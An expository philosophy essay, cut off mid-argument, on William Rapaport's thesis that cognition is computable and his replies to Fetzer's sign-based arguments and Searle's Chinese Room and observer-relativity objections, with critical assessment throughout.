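# William Rapaport's argument that cognition could be computing

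## The thesis that cognition is computable, whether or not the brain computes

William J. Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, defends a form of computationalism, the family of views that explain thinking in terms of computation. Most computationalists hold that the brain is a kind of computer. Rapaport makes the weaker claim that algorithms could produce thinking, whether or not the brain computes. He still concludes that a computer running the right algorithms would think.

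Rapaport developed the view in argument with two other philosophers, James Fetzer and John Searle. Fetzer holds that minds use signs in a way computers cannot, and that most human thinking does not follow algorithms. Searle devised the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone follows a program for conversing in Chinese without understanding the language. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle argued that the question in his title has no clear sense. Rapaport stated his own thesis in *How minds can be computational systems* (1998) and used it to argue against Fetzer. He answered Searle in *Searle on Brains as Computers* (2007), and Fetzer again in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind* (2012), the fullest statement of the view. A chapter, *Syntactic semantics and the proper treatment of computationalism* (2018), restates it, and he discussed Searle again in a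 survey, *What Is a Computer?* (2018).

### Algorithms and computable functions

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite set of unambiguous instructions that reaches a goal in a finite number of steps. Alan Turing made this informal idea exact in 1936 by describing an imaginary device, the Turing machine. It has a table of instructions and a tape divided into squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. Each instruction gives the action for a particular symbol in the current square, which is either to change the symbol or to move one square left or right. Suppose the tape reads 1110, which stands for three, and the machine starts at the left. It can add one with two instructions: if the square holds a 1, move right; if it holds a 0, change it to a 1 and stop. The tape then reads 1111, which stands for four.

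A universal Turing machine takes the table of any other Turing machine as part of its input and then does what that machine would do. An ordinary programmable computer is roughly a physical version of one. Other mathematicians proposed different definitions of "algorithm", such as Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, and all of them proved equivalent to Turing's. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions capture everything people mean by the word.

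In mathematics, a function is a set of input-output pairs in which no input has two different outputs. The function that adds one, for example, consists of the pairs (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on. A function is computable if some algorithm gives the right output for every input. This definition doesn't specify how the pairs come about in nature, and Rapaport's thesis depends on that.

### Computable but perhaps not computed

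In 2012, Rapaport stated the thesis as "cognition is computable", meaning that some algorithm, or more likely a family of algorithms, computes the functions that make up cognition. He uses "cognition" broadly to cover belief, language, memory, planning and reasoning, and also emotion and consciousness.

According to the more familiar slogan, cognition *is* computation, meaning that the brain does what it does by computing. Rapaport claims only that what the brain does is computable, and he leaves the question of how to neuroscience. Whatever computation produces is computable, but a process can be computable without being carried out by computation. His example in 1998 was the solar system. The planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, and an algorithm can calculate their future positions, yet one can reasonably deny that the solar system is computing anything.

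Neurons are a more serious case. They signal by brief electrical pulses, and a sequence of these pulses is called a spike train. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has argued that spike trains in groups of neurons do not form strings of digits, and that what the neurons do is therefore not computation. Even if he is right, the neurons still turn inputs into outputs, perhaps turning the pattern of light from a face into recognition of a friend. Whether an algorithm could get from the same inputs to the same outputs remains an open question. Rapaport observes that a different mechanism might do it, working on different basic elements in a different and possibly non-biological medium. If Piccinini is right and such a mechanism is possible, "cognition is computable" would be true even though "cognition is computation" would be false of human beings.

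In 1998 Rapaport did not believe that human minds work non-algorithmically, but he wanted a computationalism that would hold even if they turned out to. This makes the thesis hard to refute with facts about neurons. The failure of programmers cannot refute it either, since he insists, correctly, that a task nobody has yet programmed may still be computable. A proof that no algorithm could produce some piece of cognition would refute it, but he finds none of the existing attempts convincing. He responds by treating the thesis as a working hypothesis and asking how much of cognition is computable. In 1998 he could point to most reasoning, game playing, much of language and significant parts of vision and planning. By 2012 he suspected that whatever was left over would be "negligible and ignorable". This is unproven, and few people would ignore the remainder if it included consciousness.

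Rapaport derives from the thesis what he calls the implementational implication, that if cognition is computable, then anything that carries out the cognitive computations is itself cognitive. He adds "to the extent that", so a partial success would give a partly cognitive machine. He says the implication holds even if humans do not carry out those computations. He compares the word "thinking" to "flying". People first knew flying as something birds do, then abstracted from feathers and flapping, and now apply the word literally to aeroplanes. He expects the use of "thinking" to broaden in the same way. He also doubts that the point applies only to computation. If cognition turned out to need differential equations instead of algorithms, anything that implemented the right equations would presumably be cognitive too.

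Computability alone does not establish this implication. An algorithm can compute the course of a thunderstorm without producing any rain. The implication also requires the premise that cognition is more like addition than like rain, since anything that produces the right sums in the right way is adding. Rapaport's critics mostly reject that premise, and they can do so while accepting his thesis that cognition is computable.

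### Fetzer's argument from dreams

Fetzer's "dynamic" argument goes after the thesis directly. In Rapaport's reconstruction it has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Programs govern computers, and a program is a causal model of an algorithm.
2. An algorithm arrives at a definite solution to a problem in a finite number of steps.
3. Most human thinking, including dreams, daydreams and ordinary thought, is not a procedure of that sort.
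4. So programs, understood as models of algorithms, do not govern most human thinking.
5. So minds are not computers.

The argument is somewhat persuasive. A daydream has no problem to solve and no point at which it is finished, and it would be odd to call one incorrect.

Rapaport accepts the second premise as a definition but replies that algorithms, so defined, are the wrong thing to argue about. Computers also run what he calls procedures, which are like algorithms but need not halt or give the right answer. A cash machine, for example, ought to keep running until somebody switches it off. In principle, one could find the perfect chess move by writing out every possible game, but no one has the space or the time. Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess program, instead ran an algorithm for a related problem, finding a move that is good enough, and it sometimes lost. It worked the same way whether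 it won or lost. If a program can be fallible and open-ended, the fact that thinking is both does not show that no program could produce it.

Procedures may also interact with their surroundings as they run. Rapaport models such procedures on Turing's oracle machines, which can stop and consult an outside source for an answer. An oracle could in principle supply answers that no algorithm could find, so "computable" may no longer mean what it meant at the start. In 2018 Rapaport noted that an ordinary Turing machine can simulate any interactive machine whose inputs are computable. On that account, anything non-computable would come from the surroundings, and the mind's own contribution would still be computable.

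In his other reply, Rapaport concedes the third premise, at least for some thinking, but denies that it matters, because an algorithm can produce something that is not itself an algorithm. For example, a picture of a circle can be a computer file, an array of pixels that reduces entirely to 0s and 1s. A flatbed plotter, a device that moves a pen across paper, can draw the same circle in ink. A program calculates where the pen should go and sends the commands. The ink line is continuous, is not made of 0s and 1s, has no steps and solves no problem, but an algorithm produced it. Rapaport suggests that dreams could be like the ink line, and perhaps pains could be too.

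This answers Fetzer, because the third premise is about what dreams are, while the conclusion needs a premise about what could produce them. But the plotter is an awkward example for someone who also holds the implementational implication. If the same program runs with no plotter attached, there is no drawing. If dreams are related to the brain's procedures as the ink line is to the program, then something has to do what the pen does, and a computer that only ran the procedures might have everything except the dream. Rapaport could reply that the dream consists of further states of the procedure itself and needs no pen. That may be so, but then the dream is more like the pixel file, and the plotter no longer illustrates it.

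Rapaport is cautious about dreams themselves, since nobody knows what they are. On one standard view, they are the sleeper's interpretations of random neuron firings as if those firings had outside causes. If the waking brain's interpretation of its signals is computable, then on that view dreaming would be too. Stream-of-consciousness thinking might come from spreading activation, in which activity at one concept in a network passes to its neighbours, so that one thought calls up another in no obvious order. Researchers have built computational theories of both, and Rapaport says Fetzer has to explain why those theories must fail. That seems fair, since Fetzer's argument claims to show impossibility, but the existence of a theory is only weak evidence that it is true.

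Fetzer and Rapaport disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Fetzer denies that human thinking consists in executing algorithms. In 1998 Rapaport allowed that some actual thinking might not, but held that cognition could still be computable, just as it is possible to drive between two towns joined by a road even if someone walks.

### Searle's three questions

Searle began his 1990 address by dividing the idea that the mind is the brain's software into three questions. The first was whether a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain. He thought it obviously could, but that this meant little, since by the Church-Turing thesis a computer can simulate anything that people can describe precisely enough as a series of steps, including the weather and the New York stock market. The second was whether the mind is a program. He thought it obviously was not, because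 programs consist of formal rules for handling symbols and minds have contents, which is what he took the Chinese Room to show. The third was whether the brain is a digital computer. He thought this question was too ill-defined to answer yes or no.

Rapaport's 2007 paper disputes all three answers. He agrees that the brain can be simulated, but objects to the word "trivially". He argues that any description of the brain will be partial, so any simulation will be too, and we have to ask what it leaves out. If the simulation's effects in the world were indistinguishable from a person's, he would count whatever was missing as a detail of implementation. He also denies that a simulated brain's behaviour must be non-mental merely because simulated weather is not weather.

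On the second question, Rapaport thinks Searle should have asked about a process rather than a program. A program is a static text that may never run, so it does not guarantee a mind. A process is a program in execution, a physical thing with causes and effects. He says it is at least possible that the mind is such a process, since processes can have contents. Searle would reply that running the program adds nothing, because the person in the Chinese Room does run it. Rapaport's correction is sound, but it does not answer the Chinese Room argument. For that he needs his separate theory of how symbols acquire meaning.

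In 2012 Rapaport made the idea of a process more specific by proposing that a mind is a virtual machine, roughly a computer that exists as a running program on another machine. His example is an app that makes an Android phone behave as a Nintendo Game Boy, so that it plays the games without any Game Boy hardware. He says a human mind is likewise implemented in the nervous system, and a robot's mind would be implemented in a computer.

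The proposal makes it easy to see how one kind of mind could run on two kinds of material. But it assumes more than Rapaport's thesis does, because he describes the human mind as *computationally* implemented in the nervous system. Elsewhere he leaves that strong claim about brains for neuroscience to settle. If Piccinini is right about spike trains, human minds are not virtual machines in this sense, although cognition might still be computable and a robot's mind might still be a virtual machine.

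Rapaport says that whether the brain is a digital computer is an empirical question. He prefers to ask whether a computable function can describe the brain's mental behaviour. He is open to finding that some brain processes are not computational, but he rejects the idea that a philosopher could settle the matter by reasoning alone.

### The wall that runs WordStar

Searle's reason for thinking the question ill-defined is the most original part of his address. It threatens Rapaport's argument even though that argument does not require the brain to compute. According to the implementational implication, whatever carries out the cognitive computations thinks. So if there is no fact about which things carry out which computations, there is no fact about which machines think.

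Searle starts from the computationalist claim that one can build a computer out of anything, whether levers and water pipes, cats, mice and cheese, or pigeons trained to peck in the right order. He contrasts computers with carburettors, which can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because a carburettor has to have certain physical effects. A computer only needs states that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s, and nearly anything has such states. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same form as the program. On this view, a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

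He conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the wall, but he thought a deeper problem would remain. An observer assigns syntax, by which he means the identity of symbols and the rules for handling them. It is not a physical feature like mass. Someone might find an object shaped like a chair in a forest, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. Similarly, someone might find a pattern in a brain that matches the text editor vi, but the brain would not be computing anything until someone interpreted it that way.

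Rapaport replies that this gets syntax backwards. By syntax he means relations among the parts of a system, and these relations hold whether or not anyone observes them. If an observer *can* assign 0s and 1s to an object, that is a fact about the object. For example, a copy of the text editor vi is still a copy of vi even if nobody ever opens it. He also thinks the chair is a bad comparison, since a chair is an artefact and computation is a mathematical notion. Finding a computation in nature would be more like finding a set of objects that satisfies the mathematical definition of a group, and nobody thinks such a set needs a user.

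This answers the charge that computation depends on observers, but it doesn't answer the objection about the wall and may even strengthen it. If it is a fact about an object that it allows an assignment of 0s and 1s, and every object allows one, then it is a fact that everything computes. In 2007, Rapaport seems not to have minded this conclusion much. Searle had ridiculed the idea that a nail computes how far to travel into the board, and Rapaport answered that it does. He said the same of the solar system, which nine years earlier had been his example of something whose behaviour might be computable without being computed. By this standard, it is hard to see how the brain could fail to compute, and his thesis's central distinction between being computable and being computed loses most of its use.

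By 2018 Rapaport preferred the firmer position that some things, including the wall, are not computers. His reason was that he cannot use the wall to write a letter or to add two and two. That is surely true, but it is a fact about users, and Searle said that being a computer comes down to facts about users.

The reply needs a test that doesn't mention a user, and David Chalmers had already supplied one. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) was mainly a response to a more detailed argument by Hilary Putnam. The exact physical condition of a rock never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, so one can divide the period into seven stages, label the odd ones A and the even ones B, and claim that the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, just as a certain two-state machine would. Chalmers objects that this matches the rock to only a single run of the machine,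 whereas the machine's table also specifies what it would do in circumstances that never arose. For example, a computer running WordStar would have deleted a letter if someone had pressed the delete key. To implement a program, a system must meet the condition that *if* it were in a given state with a given input, it *would* go into the state that the program requires. Searle's wall almost certainly fails this test.

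Chalmers himself showed that the requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Any object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is put can meet it for every machine that takes no input. He therefore looked at machines whose states have several parts, and required each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, with the regions affecting one another as the program specifies. A contrived implementation of a machine with only three parts would have to triple in size at every step, making it about 5 × 10^47 times larger after a hundred steps, and no wall grows like that. Chalmers admitted that such implementations remain logically possible and that he had no finished condition to exclude them. He also granted Searle a weak kind of observer-relativity. A physical system usually implements several programs at once, and people's purposes affect which of them they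 choose to talk about, but not whether the system implements a given one.

This seems enough for Rapaport's argument, provided that he accepts the stricter standard and gives up the nails example. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, similarly concluded that the key premises in the later book version of Searle's argument need further support. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, defends the computational view without relying on such objections. He accepts that anything can count as a computer and that calling the brain one is a decision, but he denies that this makes the science empty. He argues that neuroscientists turn to computation to explain how the brain manages a task that they describe in terms of what its signals represent, and that they have no such task in mind for stomachs or washing machines.

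Searle also objects, independently of the wall argument, that a pattern shared by a brain and a computer would not by itself explain how the brain works. A word processor simulates a typewriter very well, but that doesn't show that typewriters run word-processing software. Rapaport agrees, answering "Of course not." Searle wants to know how the human brain works, which requires biology, whereas Rapaport wants to know what the brain does and how anything at all could do it.

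## How relations among symbols could amount to meaning

### The Chinese Room

Searle imagines himself alone in a room while people outside slip sheets of Chinese characters under the door. He knows no Chinese, so the characters mean nothing to him, but he follows English instructions, as a computer follows a program, to work out which characters to send back. His replies are so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a Chinese speaker, even though he still doesn't understand any Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but cannot make it really understand. He also draws a broader conclusion against the theory that human minds are computer-like systems.

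The reasoning behind the story starts from the two points that Searle repeated in his 1990 address, that programs consist of formal rules for symbols (syntax) and that minds have contents (semantics). He adds that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which he regards as a logical truth, and concludes that no program is enough by itself to give a system a mind. Rapaport (1988) called the added premise "empirically false" in *To Think or Not to Think*, a review of the book in which Searle laid the argument out this way. With his theory of "syntactic semantics", Rapaport tries to show how syntax could be enough.

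The theory draws on two replies to Searle. According to the systems reply, the person in the room is only the processor, and the whole system of person and instructions understands Chinese. Rapaport (2007) points out in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* that the logician Hartley Rogers described nearly the same set-up in 1959 to explain Turing machines. Rogers imagined a man in a box with slots for input and output, and identified the computer with the man, the box and the instructions together. We don't expect a processor to know what it is doing, so the man's ignorance of Chinese is weak evidence about whether the system understands it.

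The system still needs meanings. The robot reply is to give the room a camera and other sensors, so that it can look at hamburgers as well as process the word for them. Searle answered that the camera would only deliver more symbols. Rapaport agrees, but argues that "more symbols is all that a cognitive agent gets", so if people understand anything, symbols must be enough. He defends this with three principles, which he calls internalism, syntacticism and recursive understanding.

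### Internalism and the pink ice cube

Internalism is the principle that a thinker has direct access only to its own internal representatives of things, never to the things themselves. Rapaport gives several reasons for it. About a tenth of a second passes between light striking the retina and the resulting experience, so people are aware of a thing as it was slightly earlier. Each eye also produces its own image, and a person can notice both images of a single object. A word like "unicorn" has nothing in the world to refer to, so its meaning has to be something like a mental concept. Rapaport prefers to treat all words alike, so he says the same about "horse".

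His main example is a pink ice cube, which he borrows from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Light bounces off the cube into a person's eye. The retina turns the light into electrical and chemical signals, which travel along the optic nerve to the visual cortex, and certain neurons fire. The person sees something pink and cubic, though nothing in the brain is pink or cubic. If the person later imagines the cube, presumably the same or similar neurons fire. Other neurons fire when the person thinks "That's a pink ice cube." The brain binds the two sets of firings together, either because the visual ones cause the verbal ones or because the light causes both.

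When a robot faces the cube, light enters its camera, and a vision program turns the signal into a representation of the cube in the formal language the robot uses to store knowledge. The robot stores the thought "That's a pink ice cube" in the same language and links it to that representation. In both the person and the robot, a chain of physical causes leads from the cube to an internal representation of it, but the connection between that representation and the words "ice cube" is entirely internal. Neither can get outside its own representations to check them against the cube, though the person can pick the cube up, and so can the robot if it has an arm.

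Rapaport concludes that the two do not differ significantly. He leaves aside how neurons produce the experience of pink, which he acknowledges is a version of the "hard problem" of consciousness, so the comparison covers only what the thoughts are about.

Indirect access doesn't obviously make meaning internal. An astronomer may know of a distant planet only from a regular dip in the light of its star. But when she says that the planet is hot, her word refers to the planet, not to the evidence on her screen.

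Hilary Putnam made a similar point with his Twin Earth thought experiment, which imagines a planet just like Earth except that a different chemical fills its rivers. People on the two planets could associate exactly the same ideas with "water" and still use the word for different substances. In *Semantics as Syntax* (2017), Rapaport responds that no single thing is *the* meaning of a word. A word's relation to an idea is one kind of meaning, and its relation to stuff in the world is another. That seems right, but then the case for internalism shows at most that the first kind is in the head.

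Rapaport has a better argument, which doesn't depend on internalism. In 1988 he wrote that if people can somehow link their words directly to things, he saw no reason why a computer couldn't do it too. The ice cube example supports him, because someone who grants that the person is thinking about the cube, but denies that the robot is, has to explain what the robot lacks.

### Syntacticism

Rapaport gets from internalism to his second principle by using both "syntax" and "semantics" in a wide sense. He uses "syntax" for relations among the members of any one set and, following the philosopher Charles Morris, takes semantics to be the study of relations between two sets. On this usage, grammar is only a small part of syntax, and networks of neurons and even the world have a syntax. He uses "mark" for a symbol considered apart from any meaning.

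If S is a set of words and T is a set of their meanings, the relations between S and T are semantic. Combining S and T gives a single set, U. The relations among the members of U include those among the words, those among the meanings, and those between words and meanings. All of them are syntactic, because syntactic relations are by definition relations among the members of a single set.

Searle once asked whether anybody was willing to say "straight out" that syntax is the same thing as meaning. Rapaport quotes the question at the start of *Semantics as Syntax* and then says that they are the same. When Cem Bozşahin argued in 2018 that computers cannot be syntactic machines all the way down, Rapaport replied that year with *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down*.

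A truth table is a small example. Logicians use this one to give the meaning of "and":

| P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| T | T | T |
| T | F | F |
| F | T | F |
| F | F | F |

The table relates sentences to truth and falsity, which sounds like semantics. Everything in the table is a mark, and a machine can fill it in by matching shapes, so in Rapaport's terms the machine does semantics by doing syntax.

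Exchanging T and F throughout the same table produces the table for "or". The pattern of marks therefore doesn't settle whether the last column belongs to "and" or to "or", unless something makes T stand for truth. Rapaport could add more marks, perhaps by linking T to the sentences the system is prepared to assert. That would help, but the account would then depend on what the system does with the marks as well as how they are arranged.

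Rapaport's use of the argument about U also leaves a gap. In the argument, T contains the meanings themselves. But when he explains how someone in the Chinese Room could learn the word for hamburger, he notices that an actual hamburger would have to go into the system, and he puts in a representative of one instead. The set inside the head therefore contains the word and an image, and the relation between those is syntactic, as he claims, but the relation between the image and the hamburger isn't in the set. In *Yes, She Was!*, Rapaport (2010) suggests that even that relation is syntactic from the point of view of God or Nature, because words and hamburgers both belong to the set of everything there is. By that standard, though, semantics would be syntax in any universe with words, whether or not computers could understand them.

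An anonymous referee of the 2012 paper made a blunter objection, which Rapaport printed in his notes. The referee wrote that semantics concerns objects and events in the world, so there can be none inside a system of signs. Rapaport called this "simply false". He argued that semantics can also concern mental concepts, and reported that a specialist in the theory of signs had told him many in the field consider talk of objects in the world simplistic, "if not blasphemous". Ordinary usage partly supports him, since saying that the French "chat" means "cat" relates one word to another, but this translation only helps someone who already understands English.

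### Recursive understanding and its base case

Rapaport says that one can understand one thing through another only if one already understands the second thing. If that understanding always came through something else, there would be an endless regress. So the chain has to stop at something that people understand through its own internal relations alone, by getting used to it. He quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that "in mathematics you don't understand things. You just get used to them."

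In *Semantics as Syntax*, he lets readers try this. He lists some marks (A with various numerals, F0 to F3, R and some punctuation) and gives rules for combining them. One rule allows the string R(F3(A, B), A; B). He explains only later that F3 means "if … then" and that R means that one thing follows from others, so the string means that B follows from "if A then B" and A. The system is elementary logic. Readers who know logic then feel that they have understood the system, but they have done so by relating it to another domain. Rapaport maintains that someone who just kept working with the marks would have come to understand them anyway.

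His colleague Stuart Shapiro wondered whether this base case gives understanding or only the impression of it. One of their examples was the sentence "During the Renaissance, Bernini cast a bronze of a mastiff eating truffles." Many people think they understand it even though they have only a vague idea of what a mastiff or a truffle is. Rapaport replied that they still have a syntactic understanding of their own internal concepts. This reply labels their state as understanding but doesn't show that it is more than a feeling of understanding.

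Whether relations among symbols can amount to meaning probably depends on the subject. A chess player who knows how a bishop moves and how it can combine with the other pieces isn't missing anything about what the bishop means. Logic is plausibly similar, which makes it a favourable example for Rapaport. Truffles are different, because someone could know every sentence ever written about them and still be unable to pick one out. Rapaport himself says in *Yes, She Was!* that the person in the room could not understand everything about hamburgers just by reading, and would also need sights, smells and textures. He also allows that the dispute over whether working with marks can ever amount to understanding may come down to a clash of fundamental intuitions.

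### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this difficulty its usual name, the symbol grounding problem, in 1990. A dictionary defines every word using other words, so someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese could look up characters forever without learning what any of them referred to. If a computer's symbols are defined only by other symbols, the computer seems to be in the same position.

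Rapaport replies that the brain is in that position too. All its sensory input, thoughts and concepts are neuron firings in one network. A description of that network by itself would be purely syntactic, yet people understand language. This shows that having everything in one network doesn't prevent understanding, but it doesn't follow that the relations inside the network supply the understanding. The firings that represent pink normally occur because something pink is in front of the eyes, and a description of the network by itself leaves out that cause.

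The same issue came up between Rapaport and an earlier critic, Neal Jahren. In *Can semantics be syntactic?* (1990), Jahren argued that Rapaport's case seems convincing only because it assumes the foundations of strong AI, Searle's name for the view that the right program is enough for a mind. Jahren also took the theory to imply that the meaning of "red" is its place in a network, as a kind of colour, a property of apples and so on. Rapaport answered that this leaves out a crucial link to a node that represents the sensation of redness. That is a good answer, but the node presumably represents red rather than green because red things activate it, which is not a relation among marks.

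Without such links, internal relations leave much open about what symbols stand for, as Rapaport recognises. In 1988 he wrote that nothing could force a computer that had the axioms of arithmetic to interpret "6" as people do, and that all that matters is being able to count with the numerals. Later he asked whether someone who mastered enough of an unfamiliar network would arrive at the correct interpretation, or only at one with the right structure. The computer scientist John McCarthy told him that it would be the correct one. Rapaport left the question open and said he would settle for an interpretation that fitted the evidence and was open to correction. The right structure may be enough for numbers, since arguably a number is only its place in the structure, but it isn't enough for hamburgers.

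A computer with sensors is therefore much better placed than one without, and in 2012 Rapaport was willing to limit his arguments to computers with a sensory and motor connection to the real world. But he also considered a computer that falsely believes it has such a connection, when its whole environment is a simulation running inside it. He maintained that this would make no difference, since any agent has to internalise its surroundings. This is hard to reconcile with the ice cube example. If the causal chain from the cube is part of what makes a thought be about that cube, the deluded computer has no such thoughts, however similar it is internally.

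### Helen Keller at the well house

Rapaport offers Helen Keller as evidence that someone can escape from a Chinese Room. Keller, an American writer and campaigner, lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived in March 1887, when Keller was six, and began spelling words into her hand. Keller learned to copy the movements for "doll", but she later described this as "monkey-like imitation" and said she hadn't known that words existed. By 1 April she had learned 25 nouns and 4 verbs, but she kept confusing "mug" with "milk", and Sullivan still thought she had no idea what the spelling meant. On 5 April, Sullivan took her to the well house, pumped cold water over one of her hands and spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into the other. Keller later said that was the day she understood that everything has a name.

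On Rapaport's interpretation, Keller already had internal representatives of finger spellings and of things, both acquired through touch. At the well house she gained a way of sorting them into names and things named. Rapaport models the change in SNePS, a program that stores knowledge as a network of nodes joined by labelled arrows. SNePS can have beliefs about its nodes but not about its arrows. An arrow can therefore connect a word to a thing without the system having any beliefs about naming. To have such beliefs, it needs a node for the concept of a name. On this reading, Keller had been using words to some extent before the well house, and there she realised that she was doing so.

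This is a persuasive account of what she learned, but it doesn't fit Searle's room very well. Before Sullivan came, Keller had signs of her own, such as a pull for "come" and a push for "go". Soon afterwards, she spelled "c-a", made her sign for eating and pushed Sullivan towards the door to fetch some cake. Rapaport acknowledges that Keller could not yet have passed a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and that this makes her very different from the person in the room. The two cases are almost opposites, because Searle's person answers perfectly without understanding anything, whereas Keller understood a good deal about her surroundings but had very few words for it.

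Jason Ford objected in *Helen Keller Was Never in a Chinese Room* (2010) that Searle and Rapaport mean different things by "syntax" and "semantics". If so, syntax in Searle's sense could be insufficient for meaning even if syntax in Rapaport's wide sense is enough. Ford also pointed out that the person in Searle's room can never connect the symbols with experiences of what they stand for, whereas Keller had her hand in the water. In his view, Rapaport had assumed some meaningful experience without acknowledging it, although the argument is supposed to start with only uninterpreted symbols.

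In *Yes, She Was!*, Rapaport answers that his definitions are broader than Searle's and include them. He illustrates this with "lawyer" and "attorney". One can explain why they are synonyms by saying that both stand for the same thing or that either word can replace the other. The second explanation mentions only words. As for experience, he says that the room should have had sensory input all along, as in the robot reply. That input consists of uninterpreted signals until the system links them to what it already has. Searle holds that experience is meaningful because it is biological, but he describes the relevant biological powers only as those that can produce perception, understanding and so on. Rapaport objects that this description is either circular or empty.

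Ford is right about the room Searle described. It had only written symbols in it, and Rapaport does not claim that anyone could learn all about hamburgers there. Widening "syntax" also partly changes the subject, since Searle meant rules that apply to symbols because of their shape. Someone could accept that links to sensory experience give words their meaning, agree to call those links syntax, and still think Searle was right that rules about shapes are not enough. However "syntax" is defined, though, Searle and Rapaport disagree about a room with a camera. Searle thinks the camera's signals mean nothing unless some mind already grasps what they represent, while Rapaport thinks signals linked in the right way are all that any mind has to work with.

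Keller's story is compatible with both Rapaport's view and Searle's. Both can agree that she came to understand language, and she did so with a human brain. Searle could accept every detail of Rapaport's account of the well house and still say that her neurons produced the understanding. Rapaport can fairly ask which property of neurons does this, and Searle's answer is uninformative, but that doesn't show that a robot with the same network would understand the word "water".

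## Whether computers use signs or only shuffle marks

Fetzer would also deny that the robot understands "water". Drawing on the American philosopher Charles Peirce's theory of signs, he argues that a computer's marks mean something to the people who use it but not to the computer itself. His objection doesn't depend on the robot's lack of neurons. In a definition that Konderak (2015) quotes in *On a Cognitive Model of Semiosis*, Fetzer allows that the ability to use signs may be natural or "artificially contrived", so he doesn't exclude machines from the start.

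### Peirce's signs and Fetzer's triangle

According to Peirce, a sign "stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". Suppose a walker sees smoke above a wood and thinks there is a fire. The smoke is the sign, the fire is its object and the walker is its user. Peirce calls the thought that the smoke produces in the walker the *interpretant*. The thought is itself a sign of the fire, and it can lead to further signs, such as a shouted warning. The smoke stands for the fire only in some respects, because the walker can tell from it where the fire is but not who lit it.

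Peirce distinguished three kinds of sign. An icon resembles its object, as a portrait does. An index is a cause or effect of its object, as smoke is an effect of fire. A symbol, such as the word "fire", depends on convention.

Fetzer draws the use of signs as a triangle with the sign, the user and the object at its corners. He then draws a similar figure for a computer, with one side missing:

| Side | Sign user | Computer |
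|---|---|---|
| Causation | joins sign and user | joins input and computer |
| Interpretant | joins user and object | joins computer and output |
| Grounding | joins sign and object | missing between input and output |

By grounding he means that the sign resembles the object, has a causal connection with it or has a habitual association with it.

Rapaport finds these diagrams unclear. One serious complaint is that an input doesn't usually stand for the output. If someone asks a calculator for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, the answer is 6, but the numeral "48" stands for 48, if it stands for anything, and not for 6. The lack of a grounding relation between input and output therefore doesn't show that the input stands for nothing. The diagram also leaves out information already stored in the computer, which often affects what it does with an input.

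### The static argument

Fetzer's main argument from signs, which he calls the "static" difference between computers and minds, runs as follows:

1. Computers manipulate marks on the basis of their shapes, sizes and relative locations.
2. These features have causal effects on computers, but the marks do not stand for anything for computers.
3. Minds use signs that stand for other things for those minds.
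4. So computers are not semiotic systems, meaning systems that use signs.
5. So computers do not have minds.

Rapaport accepts that computers manipulate marks by shape, size and place, but adds that they also respond to other relations among marks. On his theory, some marks in a computer can represent the meanings of others, so a computer that responds to the relations between them is working with meanings. Fetzer would presumably object that this only adds more marks.

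Another of Rapaport's replies doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. Fetzer says that a computer's marks *do not* stand for anything for the computer. Even if that were true of every computer yet built, one with a different program might use signs. To show that computers cannot think, Fetzer would have to claim that their marks *could not* stand for anything for them.

Fetzer had given two reasons for the stronger claim in the 1990s. One was that the same sign can be an icon, an index or a symbol. A footprint, for example, resembles a foot and is the effect of one, and on a map it might mark a footpath by convention. Rapaport couldn't see what this ambiguity had to do with computability. The connection is hard to see, since a program can store several uses for a mark and choose among them by context. Fetzer's other reason was that people depend on fallible rules of thumb. Rapaport replies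 that an algorithm can carry out a fallible rule, which is also his answer to the point about chess programs that sometimes lose.

Peirce doesn't clearly support Fetzer either. He once defined a sign by its effect "upon a person", and then called those words a "sop to Cerberus", because he despaired of getting his broader conception across. Rapaport infers that a sign could also have its effect on a computer. In an 1887 paper on reasoning machines, Peirce also wrote that people reasoning in their heads do "substantially the same thing" as the machines. But he thought that a machine could do only what its makers had designed it to do, whereas a mind with a pencil and plenty of paper could always go further. A universal Turing machine removes much of that contrast, since it can run any program and can use its tape as paper. This suggests that Peirce's theory could apply to computers, but Rapaport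 still has to show that they meet its conditions.

### Incardona's argument from algorithms

Rapaport offers three arguments that they do. The first comes from his former student Lorenzo Incardona:

1. To be a semiotic system is to carry out a process that mediates between marks and their interpretants.
2. Algorithms describe processes that mediate between inputs and outputs.
3. Computers carry out algorithms.
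4. So computers are semiotic systems.

The word "mediates" is there because Fetzer thinks computers merely react to their inputs, without any step that counts as interpretation. Rapaport replies that a typical program performs many operations on its input before it responds, consulting stored information as it goes. It may also change that information, so that it treats the same input differently next time.

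The argument depends on an unstated assumption that the output is an interpretant of the input. For Peirce, an interpretant has to stand for the same object as the original sign. This condition seems easy to meet in arithmetic, because "the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18" and "6" stand for the same number. But a chess program takes the opponent's move as input and outputs a move in reply, which isn't a sign of anything that the opponent's move stands for.

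An anonymous referee made the related objection that going out to eat need not be an interpretant of being hungry, since a hungry person may decide to keep working. Rapaport answered that the relation between hunger and eating is not algorithmic and so is not a case of interpreting a sign. This answer is odd because his working assumption is that an algorithm could produce a person's decisions, including whether to eat. He could instead look for the interpretant inside the program. A chess program, for example, builds a representation of the board after each move, and that is a much better candidate than the move it makes in reply.

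Even with this repair, the argument admits too much. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division with remainders:

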